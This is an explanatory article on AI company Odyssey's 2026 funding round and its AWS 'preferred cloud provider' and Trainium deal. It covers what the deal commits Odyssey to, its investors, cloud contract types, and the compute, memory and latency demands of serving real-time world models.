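# Odyssey's choice of AWS and Amazon Trainium chips in its June 2026 funding round

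## The June 2026 announcement and the companies in it

Odyssey is an AI company that builds *world models*, which predict how a scene will change from one moment to the next and show the result as video. On 17 June 2026 Odyssey announced in a press release that it had raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. In the release, Odyssey also announced a deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computers. AWS "will become the company's preferred cloud provider", and Odyssey will use Trainium, a family of AI chips that Amazon designs, alongside other chips. Amazon is both a supplier to Odyssey and an investor in the funding round.

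### Odyssey

Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke founded Odyssey in late 2023, according to the company's recruitment page, *Build something magical*. Both had worked on self-driving cars. Cameron, the chief executive, had started Voyage, which developed driverless cars for slow-moving places such as retirement communities. He sold it to Cruise, a larger firm, and became a vice president there. Hawke, the chief technology officer, was the founding engineer at Wayve, where he worked on cars that learn to drive from data. These career details come from Air Street Press' *Our investment in Odyssey*, a post by one of Odyssey's first backers.

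In a podcast interview after the funding round, Masters of Scale's *World Models*, Cameron traced the idea for Odyssey to one component of a driverless car. The cars he worked on used separate models for separate jobs. One perceived the surroundings, another planned a path, and a prediction model used the camera's view to forecast what the people and vehicles in it would do over the next five to seven seconds. Cameron thought that a model that could do this for any scene, not only roads, would be useful in many industries. He and Hawke settled on the idea after riding around San Francisco in a driverless Cruise car.

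The company's first market was film. *Two self-driving car guys take on OpenAI’s Sora, Kling, and Runway* (Kahn, July 2024) described a startup making AI video tools for professional film-makers and animators. By that November, *A new frontier for generative models* (Cameron, 2024) was discussing world models for film and games. The June 2026 press release lists many more uses, including robotics, science, healthcare, education and defence. Cameron defends this breadth, but concedes in the interview that it goes against the usual advice to young companies to pick one product and stick to it. The range is wide for a small firm. Odyssey had 55 staff in Palo Alto, London and Zurich at the time of the announcement, according to a Financial Times report that also ran in The Irish Times as *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*.

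### What a world model is

People use the term loosely, and Hawke has been careful to pin it down. In a talk that an investor wrote up as Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, he defined a world model as a learned model of *transition dynamics*, a notion from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards). Write xₜ for what the camera shows at step t and aₜ for the action that a user or machine takes at that step. The model estimates

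p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next observation, given everything seen and done so far. To run a simulation, the computer draws one next frame from this distribution, adds it to the history, reads the next action and repeats. Change the actions and a different future unfolds.

An ordinary AI video generator returns a finished clip, while Odyssey's models stream frames for as long as someone keeps watching and respond to instructions mid-stream. This is harder to do well, because every frame depends on earlier generated frames and small errors build up. The output is a stream of pixels, and press accounts that describe the models as creating 3D environments blur Hawke's distinction between his company's simulators and systems that model the shape and layout of a space. He calls the latter "spatial intelligence" and names World Labs, another startup, as pursuing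 it.

World models are usually compared with language models, which predict the next word of a text. Cameron argues for going beyond language models because written language leaves out much of what people see and do. For example, a robot lifting a coffee cup needs to notice that the cup has no lid and that its sides are plastic, and a written description may omit both facts. He also expects a system with a general model of physics to need far fewer demonstrations of each new task, such as ten cup pickups instead of the thousand a conventional system needs. In the interview, he acknowledged that Odyssey still had to prove that world models perform better in robots.

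At AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas in December 2026, Odyssey presented Odyssey-3, which it had adapted to robot arms, humanoid robots, drones and cars using a small number of examples for each. *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026) describes an internal demonstration in which two robot arms were told to switch on a lamp. The model inferred that the lamp needed plugging in first, and when one gripper could not turn the plug the right way, it passed the plug to the other. Odyssey chose and ran the demonstration itself, so it shows that the model can do this, but not how often it does. Odyssey also said that it had licensed the model to more than ten robotics and vehicle companies in about two months.

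### Training, inference and rented chips

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Odyssey-3 has 14 billion parameters. Cameron calls that large for a world model but small compared with the leading language models, which have trillions.

*Training* sets the model's parameters. The computer shows the model a stretch of video, compares its prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. A company pays for training before it has anything to offer, and for inference whenever somebody uses the product. A world model incurs inference costs throughout each session because it must keep generating new frames for every user. Cameron said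 in the interview that inference is currently the more demanding of the two for Odyssey.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. An *accelerator* is a chip that carries out thousands of these operations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD makes competing GPUs, and Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium.

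Most startups rent accelerators from a cloud company, which pays for the chips, building, electricity and cooling, and lets customers use the machines over the internet. Customers can pay by the hour or commit to using a certain amount in return for a lower price. Renting spares a firm of Odyssey's size a huge upfront cost, but it also makes the firm dependent on the cloud company's available capacity, which became a serious worry in 2026. Cameron said that capacity had been available to those who knew where to look until OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-funded AI developers, raised vast sums and began buying whatever they could. He said compute was "the problem to solve" during Odyssey's fundraising.

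*AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) describes AWS as the world's largest cloud company. AWS rents out Nvidia's GPUs as well as its own chips, and it plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Its Trainium chips handle both training and inference. Amazon reported with its first-quarter 2026 results that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium. Amazon mentions the Trainium3 generation in connection with Odyssey. On 1 December 2026, AWS unveiled a version of Trainium3 for faster inference, as reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra* (Dotson, 2026).

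AWS offers both kinds of chip, so a company can do all its computing there without using Trainium. Odyssey's choice of AWS as its preferred cloud and its plan to use Trainium are therefore separate commitments, though they appeared together in the press release.

### The funding round

Startups usually raise money in stages, selling new shares at each one. The first substantial sale is the *seed* round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. The letters show the order of the rounds and don't indicate a fixed size. A company typically raises a Series B when it has something working and wants money to expand it. One investor *leads* the round by negotiating the price and terms, and often invests the most. The other investors join on those terms.

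| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Seed | $9 million | GV |
| November 2024 | Series A | $18 million | EQT Ventures |
| February 2026 | No label | Undisclosed | None named; Nvidia's venture arm and Samsung Next invested |
| June 2026 | Series B | $310 million | Natural Capital |

The seed figures come from Fenwick, the law firm that acted for Odyssey. The first two rounds total $27 million, which The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia’s money. Now it’s raised $310M betting on Amazon* (2026) gives as Odyssey's entire funding before June. That figure is too low. Maginative's *Odyssey Raises $18M to Build AI Worlds Using Backpack-Mounted Cameras* already reported $27 million after the 2024 Series A, so the total leaves out the February 2026 investment, whose size Odyssey has not disclosed. The Next Web also calls the February investment the Series A,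 but Odyssey had used that label for the 2024 round and did not use it in its February post, *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next* (Cameron, 2026). The Series B was more than eleven times the $27 million.

Natural Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round, and reports that name Amazon as the lead investor are wrong. The press release, the Reuters story by Kalita and the notice from Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on its investment, all identify Natural Capital as the lead. Jay Zaveri, a partner at Natural Capital, called the investment the firm's largest to date. The mistake is easy to make because the Financial Times report opens with Amazon and mentions Natural Capital only among the "other participants". The lead investor's identity matters because the lead normally sets the share price, and a supplier that set the price of its customer's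 shares would have far more influence over the deal than one that accepted another investor's terms.

The other investors named in the press release are AMD Ventures, the chipmaker's investment arm; GV, formerly Google Ventures; the investment group EQT; and In-Q-Tel, a fund with ties to the CIA. The list ends with "and others." Earlier backers include Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise.

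The Financial Times reported that the $1.45 billion valuation includes the $310 million raised, so Odyssey was valued at $1.14 billion before the round. If all the money bought new shares, the round's investors together acquired about 21 per cent of the company. Amazon's portion of that stake is unknown.

An early version of Odyssey's own announcement, *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation* (Cameron, 2026), dated 8 June, puts the round at $325 million, with the same valuation and a slightly different list of investors. The reason for the $15 million difference is not public. The later figure of $310 million appears in both the press release and the lawyers' August notice, so it is safer to use.

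### What is public and what is not

The press release is the nearest thing to an official statement of the deal, and most of what it says about AWS concerns the future. Odyssey "will also use" Trainium, and the two companies "will collaborate" on research and on selling to customers. Amazon's article of the same day is marketing for Trainium, with Odyssey as its main example. It includes the announcement's only technical result, that Odyssey reached 80 per cent utilization on Trainium3. The Financial Times report is based partly on interviews with Cameron and with Ron Diamant, the Amazon vice president in charge of Trainium's design. It gives details that neither company announced, including which chips Odyssey was using at the time. Cameron spoke more freely in the later podcast, whose host disclosed that she was an investor in Odyssey. He said the company had signed "pretty significant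 compute deals", in the plural, as part of the fundraising, but he gave no figures.

Neither company has published the contract, and its length, its price, and any minimum Odyssey must spend are unknown. They also have not said how many Trainium chips Odyssey will get, how much of the $310 million came from Amazon, or whether Amazon paid entirely in cash. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Odyssey will end up paying Amazon more than Amazon invested.

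These gaps allow very different readings of the announcement. "Preferred" might commit Odyssey to spending a large sum with AWS, or very little. The Decoder reported in June that Odyssey "runs on" Trainium, but the press release had only promised that it would use the chips, and Cameron was telling the Financial Times that its tools ran on Nvidia's. Odyssey has since trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, but it may serve the model to users on a different chip. AMD, which sells accelerators that compete with Trainium, also invested in the round, as did Nvidia by some accounts. It is unclear why they would help fund a company that had just promised to favour Amazon.

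## What "preferred cloud provider" commits Odyssey to

A *preferred cloud provider* is a cloud company that a customer says it will favour. The phrase has no standard legal meaning, so the customer's obligations depend on the contract. One contract might only let the two companies use each other's names in marketing. Another might give the provider a chance to match any rival's offer, or require the customer to spend a minimum share of its cloud budget with that provider. Odyssey and AWS have not said whether their contract includes any of these terms.

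The Next Web pointed out on the day of the announcement that "preferred" does not mean "exclusive", and described the deal as diversification. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't tell us how much Odyssey has committed to AWS, because a company can promise one cloud provider a great deal of money and remain free to use others.

### Six kinds of cloud arrangement

Announcements and news reports use several terms for a customer's relationship with a cloud company, and the terms are easy to mix up.

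| Arrangement | What the customer gives up | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred provider | Depends on the contract; possibly nothing beyond its endorsement | Often better prices, engineering help or publicity |
| Primary provider | An even spread of work, since most of it goes to one company | Simpler operations and the bargaining power of a large account |
| Exclusive provider | The right to use rival clouds for the work the contract covers | Whatever the provider will pay for exclusivity, such as a deep discount or guaranteed supply |
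| Committed spend | A fixed sum, owed even if the customer uses less | A lower price |
| Reserved capacity | Payment for particular machines, busy or idle | Certainty that the machines will be there |
| Free credits | Little money, but time spent building on one provider's tools | Computing at no charge until the credits run out |

A "primary" cloud provider is the one that runs most of a customer's work. Naming a "preferred" provider states an intention, so the customer may still run nearly everything elsewhere while it moves over. Even an exclusive contract might cover only training and leave the customer free to run inference anywhere.

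Committed spend and reserved capacity both oblige the customer to pay, but they solve different problems. If a startup promises to spend $60 million over three years and uses only $45 million worth of computing, it still owes the other $15 million. The commitment gets it a lower hourly price but doesn't guarantee that the chips it wants will be available when it wants them. A reservation does, because the cloud company sets machines aside. Accelerators were scarce in 2026, so a startup might have cared more about the guarantee than the discount.

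Credits are the least binding of these arrangements. AWS gives them out through a fellowship for robotics startups that it runs with Nvidia and MassRobotics, an organisation that supports such companies. According to 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026), each group of startups gets eight weeks of cloud credits and help from AWS scientists and engineers, plus technical support from Nvidia. Seventeen companies had taken part by December 2026. A startup owes AWS nothing when such a scheme ends, but by then its data and software are on AWS, and moving them would take work.

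A single contract can combine several of these arrangements. The contract that makes AWS Odyssey's "preferred" provider might also include a spending commitment, reserved chips and initial credits. Of the six terms, only "preferred" appears in Odyssey's press release.

### The wording of the press release

The release describes a "new deal" with AWS, which "will become" Odyssey's preferred cloud provider, but gives no date for the change. It is therefore unclear from the release whether Odyssey had moved any of its work to AWS by 17 June. By December Odyssey had trained its newest model, Odyssey-3, on Amazon's chips, but it has not disclosed what share of its computing now happens at AWS.

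Preferring AWS as a cloud provider also leaves Odyssey's choice of chip open. Haranas reported from AWS's December conference that Matt Garman, the company's chief executive, claims it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs. Sri Elaprolu, who leads an AI science and engineering team at AWS, told 智东西 that the company's principle is to offer a wide range of technology and let customers pick the combination that suits them.

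The next commitment is to "collaborate on future research". Odyssey and Amazon named no project, budget or deadline, and did not say who would own the results. Amazon's Ron Diamant was a little more specific in the release, where he spoke of optimising Odyssey's models on Amazon's silicon. In practice, that means rewriting parts of a model's software to make better use of the chip. Odyssey gets cheaper or faster computing, and Amazon learns how its chip performs on an unusual kind of model. Diamant told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that Odyssey's input would help Amazon develop Trainium further.

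The companies also promised to work together on "go-to-market" efforts, which cover everything involved in getting a product to paying customers, including choosing whom to sell to, setting prices, advertising and making sales calls. Kalita, reporting for Reuters, described them as efforts to bring Odyssey's models to market, particularly for applications that need a lot of computing.

AWS has standard ways of doing this with the companies it calls partners. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, describes a system through which partners plan joint advertising and selling with AWS and apply for *market development funding*, money a supplier gives a partner to promote products connected with the supplier's own. Joint selling could be valuable to Odyssey, a firm of 55 people, because AWS already has relationships with many of the manufacturers and robotics companies that might want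 a world model. Odyssey would otherwise have to approach them one by one. AWS also benefits if those companies then run Odyssey's models on its machines.

Neither company has said whether Odyssey uses those partner programmes. The most visible joint marketing so far is Odyssey's customer keynote at the December conference, where it introduced Odyssey-3 to AWS customers and developers. Song reports that the two companies also presented performance figures for Trainium3 there. Odyssey has not said how many of the model's licensees came to it through AWS.

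The release contains no promise by Odyssey to spend a certain amount, stay for a certain time or avoid other clouds. Odyssey may well have made such promises, since companies rarely publish them. The Financial Times reported that Odyssey's partnerships with chip companies would offset some of the heavy cost of training and running its models, which is one hint of what Odyssey received in return. The offset could come from discounts, credits or simply the money those companies invested.

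### The promise of access to new chips

In an early version of Odyssey's announcement, Cameron wrote that the company would be "among a small number of companies with access to the latest Trainium chips" and that it was the first world model company to receive this level of support from Amazon. That version does not contain the phrase "preferred cloud provider".

This is the text that put the funding round at $325 million. It is dated 8 June, but a copy from 28 May already carries that date, so Odyssey had prepared it in advance. The company later changed the announcement. On 17 June, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026) linked to Odyssey's page as the source for the $310 million figure. The notice that Latham & Watkins published in August repeats whole phrases of the early text but also gives $310 million. The early version is therefore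 good evidence of what Odyssey expected a few weeks before the announcement, but not of the final terms.

Two other reports support part of the promise. Kalita reported that the deal gave Odyssey access to Trainium, and the Financial Times reported that Odyssey would deploy Amazon's latest chips. The claim that only a few companies would have such access is missing from both reports and from the press release. It may have been left out because the terms changed, or because Amazon did not want to advertise a shortage of a chip it was trying to sell. Neither company has explained the omission.

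A customer would normally expect a discount for favouring one supplier. If the claim was accurate, Odyssey may instead have been getting priority access to chips, which money alone might not have bought in the first half of 2026. It did get enough Trainium3 chips to train Odyssey-3. It is unclear whether "latest" also covers Trainium4, which Garman presented in December.

### Odyssey's earlier deal with Crusoe

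Odyssey's earlier supplier was Crusoe, a cloud company smaller than AWS that rents out Nvidia chips for AI work. According to a customer story on Crusoe's website (Crusoe, 2026), Odyssey first talked to "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies, and found their contracts rigid, long and opaque. Crusoe does not name these companies, so AWS may or may not have been one of them. The story is also an advertisement, and Crusoe has an incentive to make its larger competitors look inflexible.

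Crusoe offered Odyssey an agreement that allowed it to increase its commitments as its needs grew. Odyssey processed its video data on Nvidia L40S chips, adding machines when there was a lot to process and releasing them afterwards. It trained its models on clusters of more powerful chips, the H100 and H200. It also tested an early version of Crusoe's software for managing large groups of machines, and Crusoe prioritized the features Odyssey asked for.

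Crusoe calculated a saving of "up to 4.4x" by comparing two ways of buying computing, not by comparing its prices with those of AWS or any other cloud. If Odyssey commits to enough machines for its busiest moments, it pays for all of them all the time, whereas if it can add and release machines freely, it pays only for the average number it needs. If each machine costs the same per hour under both options, the ratio of the two bills equals the ratio of peak to average demand. A saving of 4.4 times therefore suggests that Odyssey's peak demand was about 4.4 times its average.

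A discount for commitment complicates the comparison. Let *d* be the discount on reserved machines and *u* the share of reserved hours that the customer actually uses. The reservation is cheaper only when

u > 1 − d.

With a 40 per cent discount, for example, reserving machines would save Odyssey money only if it kept them busy more than 60 per cent of the time. If it had reserved enough for its peak, it would have used about 23 per cent of the hours (1 divided by 4.4), so it would have needed a discount of more than 77 per cent to save money. A customer with such uneven demand would do better to reserve fewer machines, keep those busy and rent extra ones for the peaks.

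Odyssey had more money when it later signed up with Amazon, the largest cloud company. When it had raised only $27 million, promising to pay for machines several years ahead would have been a serious risk, because one failed model could have left it with bills and nothing to sell. With another $310 million, it could afford a longer commitment. Its demand may also have become steadier. Amazon describes world models as needing long, uninterrupted training runs, and a company that spends more of the year on such runs leaves fewer reserved hours unused.

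The market had also changed. Flexible terms are less useful if there are no spare machines to rent when a company needs them, and Cameron's account of the competition for capacity during the fundraising suggests that secure supply had become more important to Odyssey. Amazon was also now buying shares in Odyssey and looking for users of Trainium, so it had reasons to be more accommodating than an ordinary supplier. Any of these could explain the decision. There is no public evidence that AWS offered Odyssey the flexibility it had wanted earlier, and Odyssey may have accepted a stricter contract.

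Odyssey may also never have left Crusoe, but the July date on Crusoe's customer story is not evidence that it was still a customer. The story is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after the AWS announcement, but a copy existed by 9 June. The content looks older still, because it presents Odyssey-2 Pro as the company's breakthrough model, whereas the June press release leads with Odyssey-2 Max.

The Financial Times reported in June that Odyssey's tools ran on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, but did not say who supplied them. Either Crusoe or AWS could have. Cameron later said that Odyssey had signed several compute deals, which is consistent with having more than one supplier. A "preferred" provider agreement would allow that, and Odyssey would have practical reasons for it, such as renting extra machines from Crusoe when its reserved ones at AWS were full.

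Crusoe's story also shows that these descriptions bind companies very little. According to Crusoe, Odyssey wanted a long-term, strategic partner and described Crusoe as an extension of its own team. Odyssey still announced AWS as its preferred provider.

### Two companies that preferred AWS before

Other AI companies have given AWS the same title and then worked with its competitors. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models, named AWS its preferred cloud provider in 2021. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with Google Cloud that let developers train and run models from the site on Google's hardware, including its own AI chips. Google called its cloud a preferred destination for Hugging Face's work.

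Hugging Face has an unusual reason to work with several cloud providers, because its users want to run models on whichever cloud they already have. Stability AI is more like Odyssey because it trains its own models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. It chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider in November 2022. Less than a year later, Intel announced that Stability AI would be the main customer for a new supercomputer with 4,000 of Intel's Gaudi2 accelerators, which competed with Amazon's and Nvidia's chips.

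The title didn't stop either company from making a prominent deal with a competitor. Odyssey's contract could be stricter, particularly since Amazon is also a shareholder, but the word "preferred" alone is no reason to assume so.

### How much computing the round could buy

Without the contract, the size of the funding round gives a rough upper limit on what Odyssey could promise to spend. The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose Odyssey spends half of the $310 million on computing over two years and pays $3 to use one accelerator for one hour. The number of hours it can buy is

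$155 million ÷ $3 ≈ 52 million accelerator-hours.

Two years contain 17,520 hours. Dividing the 52 million by that number gives about 2,950 accelerators running day and night for the whole period.

The result depends heavily on the price, which varies with the chip, the length of the commitment and the customer's bargaining power.

| Assumed price per accelerator-hour | Hours that $155 million buys | Accelerators running constantly for two years |
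|---|---|---|
| $2 | 78 million | 4,420 |
| $3 | 52 million | 2,950 |
| $4 | 39 million | 2,210 |
| $6 | 26 million | 1,470 |

The $2 to $4 an hour that Cameron quoted to the Financial Times can't be used to choose a row, because it is the cost of serving one user for an hour. One accelerator might serve several users, or one user might need more than one accelerator.

Uneven demand would leave some of the computing unused. If Odyssey reserved 2,950 accelerators to cover its busiest periods, and its peak was still 4.4 times its average, only about 670 would typically be in use. Free credits or income from customers would let Odyssey use more computing than the $155 million could buy.

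Even the highest figure in the table is small for AWS, which plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. That is more than 450 times as many chips, without counting Trainium. OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Odyssey's payments would make little difference to AWS's income, so Amazon could afford to offer Odyssey generous terms if it wanted a good example of a world model running on its chips.

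The amount of work Odyssey can get out of its accelerators matters more than how many it has. If one chip generates twice as many frames per hour as another, it is the better buy as long as it costs less than twice as much.

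## What Odyssey's models demand of a chip

How much video a chip can generate in an hour depends partly on the model. When Odyssey announced the AWS deal, its main model was Odyssey-2 Max, an *autoregressive diffusion transformer*. Autoregressive means that it generates video in order, with each stretch depending on the ones before. Diffusion means that it makes each stretch by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does this work. *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) outlines the design but gives no timings. Runway and Apple have published detailed measurements of similar models, which give a good idea of the work involved.

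### How Odyssey-2 Max generates video

The transformer works on compressed video. It handles each short stretch as a *latent frame*, a small grid of numbers that a separate network can expand into pixels. The grid consists of *tokens*, each of which covers one patch of the picture. In a model of this type, generating the next stretch takes five steps:

1. The computer converts the user's latest action, such as a typed instruction, into numbers that the transformer can use.
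2. It fills a new latent frame with random noise.
3. It runs the transformer, which compares the new frame's tokens with each other and with stored data from earlier frames, then estimates how to make the frame less noisy. The computer applies the change and repeats this step a few times.
4. A *decoder* turns the finished latent frame into pixels, and the computer sends them to the user.
5. The computer stores data about the new frame and starts again.

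Odyssey trains the model for step 3 with a method called *flow matching*. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, use the same method for a world model of the video game Rocket League. During training, the computer blends random noise z₀ with a real latent frame z₁:

z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real frame). The network learns to estimate z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the picture. To generate a frame, the computer starts at τ = 0 and moves in the estimated direction.

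Many small moves give a better picture than a few large ones, but each move requires a full pass through the transformer. Odyssey therefore *distils* the model, which means training it further to get a similar result in fewer passes. It has not said how many passes Odyssey-2 Max needs. Runway's model uses four and Apple's uses two.

The stored data from earlier frames is called the *KV cache*, after the "keys" and "values" that a transformer computes for each token. Keeping them saves the computer from processing the whole history again for every new frame, but they take up a lot of memory. *Quant VideoGen* (2026) gives the size as

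2 × L × (H × W × T) × d × b,

where L is the number of layers in the network, H × W × T is the number of tokens (height, width and time), d is the count of numbers per token in each layer, and b is the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. In one video model with 27 GB of parameters, the cache for just five seconds of fairly low-resolution video takes about 34 GB.

At that rate, a minute of video would need about 400 GB, more than an H200 or B200 holds. Developers therefore often keep only the most recent frames, which makes the video somewhat less consistent. Odyssey-2 Max combines recent detail with longer-range context, and Cameron says its proprietary cache design handles sequences up to 20 times longer than earlier work.

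### The 50-millisecond budget

In the Masters of Scale interview, Cameron said that a world model has "50 milliseconds to simulate forward in time". According to Odyssey's documentation, Odyssey-2 Pro, the predecessor of Odyssey-2 Max, produces a new frame every 50 milliseconds, or 20 frames a second. The launch post, *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (Cameron, 2026), gives its rate as 22 frames a second. Odyssey says that Odyssey-2 Max also runs in real time but gives no frame rate.

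A model can generate more than one frame per step. Hu and colleagues' system takes about 70 milliseconds per step but generates two frames each time, so it can keep up with a stream of 20 frames per second. If Odyssey's models also generate several frames per step, they take fewer than 72,000 steps an hour, and each step can last longer than 50 milliseconds.

Making frames in groups slows the response to a user's input. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, gives the example of a model that makes 30 frames in one second as a single batch. Its frame rate is 30 a second, but a user who presses a key waits a full second to see the effect. The study's target is a response within 50 milliseconds, because people start to notice delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

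Generating the picture is only part of the work that has to fit into this time. Chou and colleagues timed the fastest comparable model they could find, running it on one B200. It took 272 milliseconds to respond: 83 for the two denoising passes, 42 for another pass to update the cache, and 147 for the decoder. They replaced the decoder with a much simpler network that takes 1 millisecond, cut the cache update to 2 milliseconds, and sped up the transformer. The total fell to 36 milliseconds with no loss of quality on their benchmark.

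Any safety check on the output also has to fit within the time available. Cameron mentioned the 50 milliseconds while explaining why safeguards are difficult for world models. A pause in a live simulation freezes the picture, whereas a language model can pause for longer before it answers.

A model that makes a whole clip at once avoids the deadline. It refines the beginning, middle and end together, so users cannot change the action partway through, and a slow chip only delays the finished clip. A small model of this kind, Wan 2.1, took 30 seconds per clip in Chou and colleagues' tests. A cloud company can queue such jobs and run them whenever a chip is free. Odyssey can do the same with some of its work, because its developer service also accepts a list of timed actions in advance and returns a finished video.

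### Arithmetic and memory speed

A chip can be slow at a task because it cannot do the arithmetic fast enough or because it cannot fetch the numbers from memory fast enough. Engineers use the *roofline model* to work out which limit applies. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the highest speed a chip can reach is

min(P, B × I),

where P is its peak arithmetic speed, B is the speed of its memory, and I is the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches. If I is low, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

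Each second, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory. To stay fully busy, it must therefore do about 590 operations for each byte it reads. A language model writing for one user falls far short of this because it produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads every parameter and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) calculates that an H100 needs at least 21 milliseconds per token just to read a model's 70 billion 8-bit parameters.

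The usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that each parameter the chip fetches is used for all of them. Ignoring the cache, about 300 users (590 ÷ 2) would bring the H100 to its balance point. A video model gets the same benefit with a single user, because the transformer processes the hundreds of tokens in a latent frame together.

Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues (2026), in *Runway Characters*, measured this in a model with 57 billion parameters that animates a talking character. Each latent frame has 757 tokens, so each byte of parameters supports about 1,500 operations, well above the H100's balance point. The model processes each latent frame in four passes, and the parameter arithmetic comes to roughly

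2 × 57 billion × 757 × 4 ≈ 345 trillion operations

for every four frames of video. At 24 frames a second, and with the work of comparing tokens included, one user needs more arithmetic than an H100 can deliver even at its theoretical peak. Runway uses four H100s per user. Adding a second user to the same chips would nearly double the time per step, so Runway cannot spread its costs in the way a language-model company does.

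Other parts of the step depend on memory speed or on the links between chips. Runway's engineers reduced some of these costs by changing only the software:

| Part of each step | Main limit | Before (ms) | After (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying tokens by parameters | Arithmetic | 84 | 86 |
| Maintaining the cache | Memory speed | 70 | 6 |
| Combining results from several chips | Links between chips | 29 | 21 |
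| Comparing tokens with the cache | Mostly arithmetic | 14 | 14 |
| Everything else | Mostly memory speed | 43 | 27 |
| Total | | 239 | 154 |

The original software reprocessed the entire cache on every pass, although only 757 of its 5,788 entries were new. Agarwal and colleagues changed it to process each entry once, when storing it. That brought the step under the 167 milliseconds available for four frames, and Runway could use four H100s per user instead of the eight it used at launch.

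These gains do not always carry over to another chip. Storing the cache as 8-bit numbers saved Runway 17 milliseconds per step on the H100 but added 2 to 7 milliseconds on the newer B200, where its software lacked a suitable routine. Both chips come from Nvidia, and moving to another company's accelerator could undo more of the tuning.

*StreamDiffusionV2* (2025) argues that memory speed will increasingly limit live video models, for two reasons. Chipmakers have improved arithmetic faster than memory, so a chip needs more tokens to stay busy, and developers are compressing video into fewer tokens. Chou and colleagues already found that a single latent frame could contain too few tokens to keep a B200 busy.

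Odyssey has not published its token count. If it compressed video as much as Runway does, a 720p picture would have about 900 tokens, enough to make arithmetic the main limit on an H100. Cameron says the company used roofline estimates from the start to make sure Odyssey-2 Max could run in real time on its "target inference hardware". He does not name that hardware, but Odyssey was using Nvidia chips at the time, so it may have chosen the model's size and shape to suit them.

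### What an hour of use costs

The $2 to $4 an hour that Cameron quoted for each user, on H200 and B200 chips, excludes the cost of training, according to The Irish Times. Dividing by 72,000 frames gives

$2 ÷ 72,000 ≈ 0.003 cents, and $4 ÷ 72,000 ≈ 0.006 cents

per frame. One cent therefore buys 9 to 18 seconds of simulation. This is small for a single user, but the bill grows in direct proportion to the audience. With 1,000 people using the service at every hour of the day, Odyssey would pay

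1,000 × 24 × $2 = $48,000 a day,

or $96,000 at the higher rate. Ten thousand constant users at $4 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, more than the whole funding round.

Odyssey has not said how many people share each chip, but $2 to $4 is close to the rent for one accelerator. Jeff Hawke said the single H100 that ran a multiplayer demonstration in June cost about $1.50 an hour, according to Air Street Press. Other developers also run one live session per accelerator. World Labs did so on an H100 with *RTFM* (2025), and a driving simulator in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reaches 30 frames a second on one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Larger models can need more than one accelerator. Apple's version with 14 billion parameters took 158 milliseconds to respond on one B200 and needed eight to cut that to 45.

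Live sessions are also hard to move between machines. *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (Li and Chen, 2026) studied a game-like world model that rewrites about three-quarters of its cache at every step. A server cannot rebuild that cache quickly enough from the user's past actions, so the session normally stays on one GPU until it ends. Li and Chen built a system that can copy the cache to another GPU without changing the simulation, but they had not yet combined it with a full serving system. New machines are also slow to start. Runway's take about six and a half minutes, so it keeps spares running. If Odyssey has to do the same, it also pays for idle chips, which the $2 to $4 may or may not include.

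In May 2025, *Introducing Odyssey-1* (Cameron, 2025) put the hourly cost at $1 to $2 and said it was falling fast. By June 2026 the cost had doubled, but Odyssey was serving much larger models. The company seems to have used at least some of its efficiency gains to improve the simulation, and it could do the same with cheaper computing from Amazon.

### The Nvidia chips Odyssey used before the deal

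Every accelerator that Odyssey is known to have used before the AWS announcement came from Nvidia.

| Work | Chips |
|---|---|
| Serving Odyssey-1, from May 2025 | H100 |
| Preparing video data at Crusoe | L40S |
| Large training runs at Crusoe | H100 and H200 |
| Training Odyssey-2 Max, announced April 2026 | Several hundred B200s |
| Serving users, as of June 2026 | H200 and B200 |

The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 belongs to the next generation. Runway found that a B200 multiplies 8-bit numbers about 1.9 times as fast as an H100. Crusoe also says Odyssey was among the first customers to deploy its GB200 systems, which link 72 GPUs in one rack.

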